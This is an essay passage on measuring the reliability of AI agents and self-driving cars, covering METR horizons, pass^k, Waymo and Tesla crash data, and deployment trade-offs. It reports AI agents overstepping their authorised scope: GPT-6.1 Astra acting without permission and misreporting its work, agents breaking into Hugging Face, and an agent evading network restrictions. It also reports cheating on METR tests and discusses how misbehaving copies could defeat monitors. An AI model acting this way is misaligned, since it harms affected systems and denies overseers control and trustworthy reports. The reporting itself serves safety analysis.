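This is a preprint by one author, and its results depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the available data. A rising rate could also mean that long tasks are harder for an agent than we would expect from the time they take a human. Still, the preprint weakens the reassuring reading of Ord's revision, and we shouldn't assume that an agent gets safer the longer it works.

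### Longer horizons and noisier measurements

Measured horizons have grown quickly. In early 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". The test has too few tasks that the best models fail. In January, METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, but there were still only 31 of these. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

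METR (2026) reported another problem in June. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating, which means exploiting faults in the test or breaking the task's rules instead of solving the problem. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with its standard software. A buyer can't learn much about reliability from a score if nobody is sure which of the successes are real.

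METR published a new version of the test in November. The full title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

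METR also added tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself admits few of its tasks are "punishing", so an agent can usually make a mistake and carry on, which is less often possible in surgery or driving.

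### Counting every attempt

Researchers can also measure reliability by running an agent on the same task several times. Developers of language models often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In 2024, Yao and colleagues introduced a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt independently has a 50 percent chance of success, pass@10 is 99.9 percent and pass^10 is 0.1 percent.

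Tau-bench measures how consistently an agent can complete the same task when serving simulated customers of a shop or an airline. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, solved fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt. It solved fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks in all eight attempts. Newer models do much better, but a single success rate still doesn't show how consistent they are.

HealthBench, the test of medical conversations, has a similar measure called worst-at-k, which takes k replies to the same conversation and counts only the lowest score. Suppose one model's replies all score 60, while a second model's replies score 100 or 20 equally often. Both average 60. With four replies per conversation, the first model's worst-at-k score is still 60, but the second's averages 25. A patient who gets only one reply would have good reason to prefer the first model.

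Agents are more consistent than the product rule suggests. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's 50 percent horizon. The agent always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table shows the resulting chances of repeated success, assuming the agent solves each task in the mixed third half the time.

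| Attempts that must all succeed | GPT-5's pattern | If every task were a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 42% | 25% |
| 4 | 35% | 6% |
| 8 | 33% | 0.4% |

The same clustering appears across METR's data. Zhao cites a study by Merlet Echavarría that compared the task length at which one attempt has an even chance of succeeding with the length at which four attempts have an even chance of all succeeding. The first was on average about 2.3 or 2.4 times the second. It would be four times the second if attempts failed independently at Ord's constant rate.

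This is mostly good news for someone who buys such an agent, because after a few trials the buyer can find out which tasks it handles and give it only those. Trials don't help the buyer sort cases that look alike but differ. A hospital, for example, can't tell beforehand which patients with common symptoms have a rare illness.

### Whether reliability keeps pace

Reliability has risen about as fast as capability on METR's tasks, so the ratio between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons hasn't shrunk. In the 2025 paper, the 50 percent horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80 percent horizon every 204, a difference well within the margin of error. Ord likewise reports that k changed little as the models improved.

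METR expects the horizons at higher reliability to follow the same trend. If they do, the 99 percent horizon will reach any given length a fixed time after the 50 percent horizon does. With a doubling every 3.6 months, that delay is a little under two years if the failure rate is constant, and about three years if the Weibull curve with k at 0.6 is right. Both estimates extrapolate the trend into a range where nobody has measured it.

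METR's tasks are tidy, and results on ordinary work may differ. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from late 2026, uses OpenAI's figures on its own staff's use of AI and finds that the 80 percent horizon on this work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The figures cover four months at one company, and the kind of work staff gave the AI may have changed in that time. The finding still suggests caution about applying METR's trend to messier jobs.

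### A champion with a blind spot

An average score also depends on who chooses the cases. In 2022 a Go program called KataGo was one of the best players in the world, human or machine. *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, recounts how researchers found a predictable series of moves that made KataGo blunder in a way even amateurs would not. Two years later, engineers still hadn't made the program robust against such attacks.

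KataGo's results against ordinary opponents didn't reveal the weakness, because those opponents almost never play that way. If a program loses every game that reaches a certain kind of position, and one in a million ordinary games does, the weakness adds only one loss per million games to its average, even though an opponent who knows how to reach the position wins every time.

The product rule treats failures as random, so it would be far too optimistic when a fraudster or a hacker is searching for a program's blind spots. Rare conditions can also become common without anyone intending it, for example when a new disease spreads.

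### Staying within bounds

Language models learn how to behave in training, just as they learn to write code. Developers want them to learn to stay within their authorised scope, which is the systems, data and actions the user has allowed. Staying within scope also requires reliability over many actions.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

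The model was also better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, and the two changes may be related. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to train an agent both to push through obstacles and to stop at the limits of its permission. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline.

The news reports don't say how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped, but OpenAI has published rates for earlier models. The company built a test after a group of its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the model that preceded 6.1, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra did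 so 0 percent of the time.

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on one test of whether a model stays within its task, but it did clearly worse than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on another. In simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Astra was more likely than Sol to attack targets outside its task. The technology outlet The Next Web reports that this happened in 29.2 percent of Astra's runs and 6.3 percent of Sol's, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off.

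The two tests used different situations, so both results can be right. But a rate of good conduct is also an average over the cases the testers thought of, and GPT-6 Astra's 0 percent did not predict its behaviour in the institute's simulations. A score of 0 does not prove that the true rate is zero either, because a model that oversteps 3 percent of the time has about a one in 20 chance of completing 100 independent trials without overstepping.

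### Whether checks can make up for lapses

Many people worried about AI argue that a system can fail occasionally and still be capable, but not still be safe. A mathematician can keep the one good proof out of ten, but a company can't undo the one time in ten that its agent breaks into a hospital's records. Vance feared that better engineering would produce systems that are almost always safe but still fail catastrophically in conditions nobody had anticipated.

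A commenter objected that Vance's figures left out pilots who crash on purpose. Vance replied that such pilots are more like an AI with the wrong aims than an AI that makes errors, and that these crashes are rare. Wikipedia lists eight cases on commercial flights in fifty years, some of them doubtful, out of roughly a billion flights, or about one in 125 million. This rate isn't directly comparable with those for language models, whose testers deliberately put them in tempting situations, but it shows how little deliberate misconduct people accept in a dangerous job.

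Conduct, too, can be checked and corrected. Banks require a second signature and audit the books rather than rely on every employee being honest. If a model handles a million tasks a day and oversteps in one of every 10,000, it oversteps 100 times a day. A monitor that stops 99 percent of these lapses leaves one a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the lapse. An email sent without permission is a nuisance. According to Rai, one of OpenAI's experimental models accessed an Australian health system's database, which is much more serious.

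This reply is right in principle, because what matters is whether someone can undo the failure. If a surgical robot cuts an artery through lack of skill, no check afterwards will help, but a phone call may fix the problem if an agent misbehaves by booking the wrong flight without asking.

But checks on conduct have two weaknesses that checks on skill mostly don't. First, the misconduct can damage the check. A supervisor who relies on an agent's own account of its work won't find out if the agent oversteps and then misreports it, and GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on both overstepping and misreporting. Second, copies of one model tend to fail together. A dishonest bank clerk usually has honest colleagues, but when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. If copies of the same model had been monitoring them, many might have let it pass.

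The speed of the response also matters. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. This was much faster than in July, when the attack on Hugging Face lasted from the 11th to the 13th and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until the 20th. Two and a half hours is fast enough if the agent is only talking to a chatbot, but agents often work several times faster than people, and they could do much of their potential harm in less time.

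## How safety is shown: the case of self-driving cars

A long run without an accident proves less than people tend to think. Suppose a system has probability p of failing on each independent trial. Its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. So after n trials without a failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the hypothetical mole program judged 1,000 new photographs without a mistake, it could still misjudge three patients in every thousand.

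The rule assumes that the trials contain the same mix of cases the system will meet in use, and that the system stays the same throughout. Both assumptions are doubtful for self-driving cars, because companies choose where the cars drive and keep changing the software.

### Miles without a death

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about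 435 million miles.

Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. Suppose the cars really cause 20 percent fewer deaths than people do. Over 5 billion miles, people would cause about 55 deaths and the cars about 44, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 11. A test of that length would have only a 50 percent chance of showing that the cars are safer. To raise that chance to 80 percent, the cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred test cars 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

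Counting something more common than deaths makes the test much shorter. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes, because seat belts and airbags will prevent deaths no matter who is driving. By his reading of RAND's graph, about a million miles would then be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if the cars encounter the same conditions as the human drivers they are compared with, and equally often.

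### A billion hours

Aviation has a much stricter target. Regulators expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying nonstop would need about 340 years.

NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in 1993 that no statistical method could avoid this much testing for software. One popular idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program. If each version fails once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a billion hours. But in experiments, separately written programs often failed on the same inputs. Showing that three particular programs fail independently at such low rates would take about as much testing as showing the final reliability directly.

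Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. They pointed out that someone who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for t hours without a failure should give only about even odds that it will run another t hours. Other evidence, such as a mathematical proof or a good record for similar systems, can justify somewhat more confidence. They did not think this evidence could close a gap of several nines, and they advised against designs that depend on such claims.

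Aircraft makers rely on simple designs, backup systems and detailed analysis of what each part can do. A large neural network is harder to analyse this way because nobody wrote down the rules it follows. Safety claims for learned systems therefore depend more on testing, even though testing is weakest at the levels of reliability these systems must show.

### From demonstration to service

Cars could drive themselves most of the time long before anyone could remove the driver. In 1995, two Carnegie Mellon researchers crossed the United States in a minivan whose computer steered for 98.2 percent of the 2,849 miles, while they worked the pedals. That percentage is impressive, but a driver who couldn't steer on the other 1.8 percent of the road would crash within the hour.

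Early progress was also fast on harder tests. In 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles over 142 miles of desert. The best vehicle travelled a little over 7 miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and in 2007 six completed a course through a mock town with other traffic. Google hired several of the competitors and began its own project, now Waymo, in 2009.

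Forecasts followed the demonstrations. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, eight years after Brin's forecast. Tesla started its robotaxi service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars in Austin, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025).

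This is some of the best support for the idea of fast progress followed by a long delay. But no published score of driving ability levelled off below human level in those years. The cars kept improving but were still several nines of reliability short of the standard for removing the driver. Karpathy calls this the "march of nines".

The delay also ended several competitors' efforts. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona, although a safety driver was at the wheel. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, and then dragged her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis a year later. Waymo's record is therefore that of the most successful survivor, and is weak evidence of what an average developer could achieve.

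### The curse of rarity

In 2024, Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, who work on testing self-driving cars, gave one explanation for the delay, which they called the "curse of rarity". Dangerous events are so rare in ordinary driving that nearly all the data a fleet collects contain no information about them.

On the city streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have a crash that causes serious injury or death about once every 4.8 million miles. At 25 miles per hour, driving that far takes about 190,000 hours. A camera taking ten pictures a second would record about 7 billion pictures for each such crash, and only a few dozen would show the critical seconds.

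Dangerous events are rare, which makes a driving network harder to train and to test. Almost every example it learns from is uneventful, and the few informative ones influence it erratically. Measuring a failure rate to within 20 percent takes about 100 failures, which means nearly 500 million miles of driving if the car has serious crashes as often as human drivers do. This problem overlaps with the long tail of unusual situations but isn't the same, because even a familiar event, such as a driver drifting into the next lane, may lead to a crash only once in years.

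Simulation can help by making dangerous moments common. If other drivers in a simulator cut in 1,000 times as often as they do on the road, each crash that results counts as a thousandth of a crash. In 2023 Feng, Liu and colleagues reported that a learned version of this method could measure a car's crash rate with 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer miles. But the measured rate is only as accurate as the simulator's model of how people drive.

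### Waymo's crash rates

In their first million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in two collisions serious enough to report to the police (Waymo, 2023). American drivers have about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, counting each vehicle involved. An average driver would have about one chance in three of doing at least as well as Waymo over that distance, so the result showed very little about whether the cars were safer.

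Self-driving cars have now driven enough miles to show much more about their safety. On its safety page, Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | People | Waymo | Difference |
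|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |

The last row is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, which is still a large improvement.

Waymo also sorts the injury crashes by type:

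| Type of injury crash | Expected from people | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist hit | 65 | 9 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |

Rear-end crashes fell by only 48 percent and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Careful driving can keep a car from hitting the one in front, but it can do little to prevent a hit from behind. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so the table can't show how many of the remaining crashes its cars could have prevented.

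Waymo's researchers have published the method and earlier results in peer-reviewed papers. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises the paper covering 56.7 million miles, which found 85 percent fewer serious injury crashes and 92 percent fewer pedestrian injury crashes. The result is therefore no weaker in the larger dataset.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Whether a self-driving car looks safer than a human driver depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo estimates that rate from police records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also corrects the injury crash rate for underreporting, because the American regulator estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported.

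The corrections don't change the result much. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo would have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes instead of 82 percent. Even if the baseline were twice as high as it should be, the true reduction would be 64 percent. The airbag comparison, which uses no correction for unreported crashes, gives the same result.

A harder objection is that the human baseline includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars, a point a commenter made about Vance's estimate of driver reliability. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody publishes crash rates and mileage for taxi drivers. An insurance study by Swiss Re, done with Waymo, addresses the age of the cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models. Nobody has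 made a similar comparison with sober, rested professional drivers.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the institute's researchers read 736 federal reports of crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22 percent of the crashes to the police. Over about 50 million miles in four cities, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of this kind than human drivers. They also had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, which is almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

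The results were less even across cities. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 percent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though Waymo had driven few miles there. Yet Waymo's page lists San Francisco as having the largest reduction in injury crashes, 90 percent. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash over different periods, so they may both be right. But an outsider would want to examine Waymo's human baseline for the city first, because at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles it is more than three times the baseline for Phoenix.

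Both analyses use mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. The institute couldn't calculate a rate for any other company, because none has to disclose comparable mileage.

Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's service has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the surface streets of the cities measured. On this metric, the system performs well above the human level, rather than at 60 to 80 percent of it.

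### Deaths, snow and new cities

Some safety advocates still call Waymo's data incomplete, according to Hawkins, who covers transport for The Verge. The most serious gap concerns deaths, which Waymo groups with serious injuries. The company says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

Waymo's total of 271 million miles is nearly RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies only if there are no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a man in another car was killed. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human death rate also includes deaths of that kind. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. With so few deaths expected, even a record of no deaths would prove very little.

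The low rate of serious injuries makes a low death rate likely, but it can't rule out a rare but deadly fault. Suppose the cars had a fault that killed one person every 100 million miles and did no other harm. That fault alone would match the average human death rate, yet it would add only one crash to the 67 injury crashes that Waymo has over that distance. Waymo has also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But people caused these crashes, so the reconstructions can't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

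The number of serious crashes could also be slightly too low. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report lists it as serious, and marks the severity as unknown if it hasn't obtained the report before publishing.

Snow is missing because none of the five areas gets much of it. Freeways are missing because Waymo has driven few miles on them. The baseline doesn't adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

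Self-driving cars enter each new city with almost no local evidence of their safety. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) did not compare its cars with human drivers in Atlanta or Mountain View, because the cars had driven too few miles there. Later results include Atlanta. By mid-2026, Waymo was running a public service in more than ten cities and preparing to drive without a human in four others, including Denver, where it snows. Good results in five areas are a reason to expect good results in a similar sixth, but they are much weaker evidence of how the cars will perform in a Denver winter. That change in conditions is a distribution shift, like the one that lowered the X-ray networks' scores when they were used at different hospitals.

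Software updates cause a similar problem over time. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. Researchers usually do the same with car safety systems. If one version drives 10 million miles before the next replaces it, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo would have about 7 at its usual rate. That difference is large enough to notice if a new version is as bad as a human driver, but the distance is too short to compare death rates. Waymo approves each version before release using simulations, other tests and a written argument called a safety case. The crash record then shows how well that process has worked so far.

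### Stopped school buses

If a car repeatedly passes stopped school buses without hitting anyone, its injury crash rate won't show it. American drivers must stop when a school bus's red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, began investigating reports that Waymo's cars didn't always stop.

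*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, states that the school district in Austin documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In December Waymo announced a recall of more than 3,000 cars. The recall consisted of a software update that Waymo had finished installing in November.

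The update may not have worked. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 cars, because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said the fix was complete. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* gives that date and adds that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, is running its own investigation, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. NHTSA is also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

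Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. We can't judge that record without knowing how many stopped school buses its cars have encountered since then, and schools were on holiday for about two and a half of those months. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, but nobody can say whether they do it more often than Waymo's cars without a count of encounters for both.

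Every car runs the same software, so one weakness appears in thousands of cars at once. A repair to a learned system may not work, so it needs its own test. To show that its cars now pass fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters in a row without a violation.

### Tesla's driverless miles

Tesla's service is newer, and there is less public data about it. Its first months, with observers in the cars, didn't go especially well. By February 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin, and CBS News reported that two caused minor injuries. Fortune (2026) cited an estimate by the news site Electrek that the cars were crashing once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says people do.

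That comparison was too harsh on Tesla, because it counted all of Tesla's crashes, however minor, but only the human crashes that people report. In one of Tesla's 14, a car backed into a pole or tree at 1 mile per hour. The insurance institute found that 22 percent of crashes involving automated vehicles generally were serious enough to report to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla, about three of its crashes would count, or one per 260,000 miles, which is roughly the human rate that Electrek used. But three crashes are too few to support a conclusion, and an observer was there to prevent worse ones.

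Tesla counts its driverless miles from 22 January 2026. In July, Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* covered the company's first claims. Waymo's baseline for Austin implies that people would have about 1.2 injury crashes over 380,000 miles, so an average driver would have almost a 30 percent chance of avoiding one altogether. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported the next milestone six weeks after the Fox Business article.

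The fullest account is Tesla's own safety report, which covers 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October in six cities in Texas and Florida. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* gives the report's figures. The last column of this table adds the chance that an average human driver would also record zero, if Tesla's estimates for people are right.

| Event | Tesla | People, by Tesla's estimate | Chance that a person scores zero |
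|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 0 | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Crash with an airbag opening | 0 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0 | 0.52 | 59% |

Tesla's estimate that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes is reasonable, since Waymo's Austin baseline would give about 10. Tesla's own count of zero is doubtful, because it includes an injury only if the Tesla made the first contact. Tesla describes one crash it left out, in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and the person in the SUV went to hospital. Waymo would have counted that crash. If it was the only such case, Tesla's record would still be much better than its estimate for human drivers, but the report doesn't make clear how many others there were.

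Even if Tesla's cars really had no injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, that wouldn't show whether they are as safe as Waymo's. A fleet with Waymo's injury crash rate would average about two such crashes over that distance, and would have none about one time in eight. Tesla's 113,000 miles in the rain are too few to show how safe its cars are in those conditions.

Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reported Tesla's next claim on 2 December, and noted that it wasn't clear whether the total included supervised driving or testing. In late October, the counter on Tesla's page showed 3.6 million miles and was growing by about half a million a week. At that pace it would have reached about 6.5 million by 2 December, so either the fleet's weekly mileage more than doubled or the two figures measure different things.

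Regulators are also examining Tesla. NHTSA made its first inquiry days after the launch in 2025, when the cars appeared to break traffic laws. In September 2026 it opened another into the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. The car has no steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedal, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets* (Holt, 2026) says the agency will review the process and data Tesla used. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*, NHTSA is also looking at reports that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded the speed limit near schools, though without hitting anyone.

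Some of the evidence is secret. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* describes four minor crashes in driverless service and four crashes during tests with a driver on board. People suffered minor injuries in two of the test crashes, and one person went to hospital. Tesla marked its descriptions of the four test crashes as confidential, so outsiders can't tell what the software was doing.

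### A narrower task

A person with a driving licence can drive on almost any road in almost any weather, but a robotaxi only has to handle the places and conditions its operator has chosen. Engineers call these its operational design domain. Choosing this domain carefully excludes many of the rare situations the car would otherwise face.

Detailed maps remove more of the difficulty. Before Waymo opens in an area, its staff drive the streets and record the position of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. The car then compares what it sees with the map, so it doesn't have to work out the layout of a confusing junction for the first time with a passenger on board. Mapping each new area costs money, and the maps help least where the road has just changed, for instance because of building work.

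Limits on where and how fast the cars go also make crashes less severe. Tesla's driverless trips are mainly in limited areas at low speed, and not on highways. In its 43 crash reports, the highest speed just before a crash was 29 miles per hour and the median was 1 mile per hour. A low injury rate under those conditions benefits the people on those streets, but it can't be compared with an average that includes fast roads.

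A Waymo car can also request help from a remote employee when it meets something it can't interpret. In a letter to Senator Ed Markey in February 2026, Waymo said that these employees give advice, which the software can accept or reject, but don't drive the car. The one exception is a tool for moving a blocked car forward at up to 2 miles per hour, which Waymo said it had used only in training. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* contrasts this with Tesla, whose remote operators do take control. Five of Tesla's reported crashes happened after an operator had taken control, including one into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. Tesla doesn't say how often its operators do this, so we can't tell whether five crashes is a high number.

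A crash rate per mile therefore measures the car and its helpers together, just as the care robot's record included its nurse's corrections. If remote staff resolve 99 of every 100 situations that the car can't handle, they reduce failures a hundredfold, which accounts for two of the service's nines. A service can be safe this way, but its crash rate isn't evidence that the software could manage alone.

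Remote assistance also works only while the staff can keep up. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for confirmation to staff. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

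## Whether to use a system that falls short when lives depend on it

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates, so the case for using them there is fairly easy to make. When a mistake can kill, it is harder to decide whether to use a system that still does worse than people, or one that nobody has measured well enough to compare.

### The argument for holding back

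The case against using such a system has four premises:

1. The system has plateaued below human performance.
2. Its remaining errors include deadly ones.
3. It will act so often that some of the deadly errors will happen.
4. Engineers are not close to repairing it, or to proving that it is safe as it stands.

A plateau is hard to establish, and the ones in speech recognition and protein prediction ended. But a program that kills more patients than doctors do is a bad choice today, whether or not it is improving. A plateau affects only how much people gain by waiting. If the program is improving quickly, a two-year delay may bring a much safer one. If it has stopped improving for good, waiting gains nothing, and the choice is between using it as it is and never using it.

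People make deadly errors too, so the number of deaths matters more than the number of errors. Suppose a program gives wrong advice in 5 percent of cases and a doctor in 2 percent, but 1 in 1,000 of the program's errors is fatal, compared with 1 in 100 of the doctor's. Among 100,000 patients, the program's errors would cause 5 deaths and the doctor's would cause 20. The program's errors could just as easily be the deadlier ones, and an average score doesn't show which is true.

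Frequent use makes rare errors nearly certain. A system that makes a fatal error once in 10 million actions, and acts a million times a day, will kill someone about every ten days. But if people would otherwise do the same work and make a fatal error once in 5 million actions, they would kill about two people in that time. Heavy use counts against a system only if its fatal error rate is higher than theirs, or if it leads to activity that wouldn't have happened otherwise, such as extra car journeys.

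The claim about repair and proof has the best support. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by a committee of American engineers and computer scientists, compares a leading image-recognition program's 97.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet with the one-in-a-billion error rate that safety engineers commonly allow. The committee concluded that existing learning methods cannot close this gap on their own.

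The program's error rate and the aviation limit measure different things, so the 30-million-fold gap between them can't be taken literally. The 97 percent, from a 2019 paper, is the share of photographs for which at least one of five guesses was correct. Most of the wrong guesses would hurt nobody. In aviation, one in a billion refers to catastrophic failures per hour of flight.

A better objection is that the target applies to the whole system, and the committee itself tells engineers to reach it using parts that fall short of it. A robotaxi can also be safer than a human driver without being as reliable as an airliner.

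Finally, the argument depends on the unstated premise that whatever people use instead will do less harm. If the alternative is also deadly, people will die during the wait for a better system.

### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra had already worked out how many miles self-driving cars would need to be driven to show that they are safe. In the 2017 RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and David Groves tried to estimate the harm from waiting for safer cars. They compared a policy of allowing the cars on sale when they are 10 percent safer than the average driver with policies of waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

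*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes the model behind the estimate. The user enters assumptions about how much miles driven will grow, how the safety of ordinary cars will change, when and how widely people will adopt automated cars, how much extra driving will result, how safe automated cars will be at first and later, and whether older ones can be upgraded. The model then calculates road deaths each year with and without automated cars.

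RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 scenarios they ran:

| | Early sale | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of American miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

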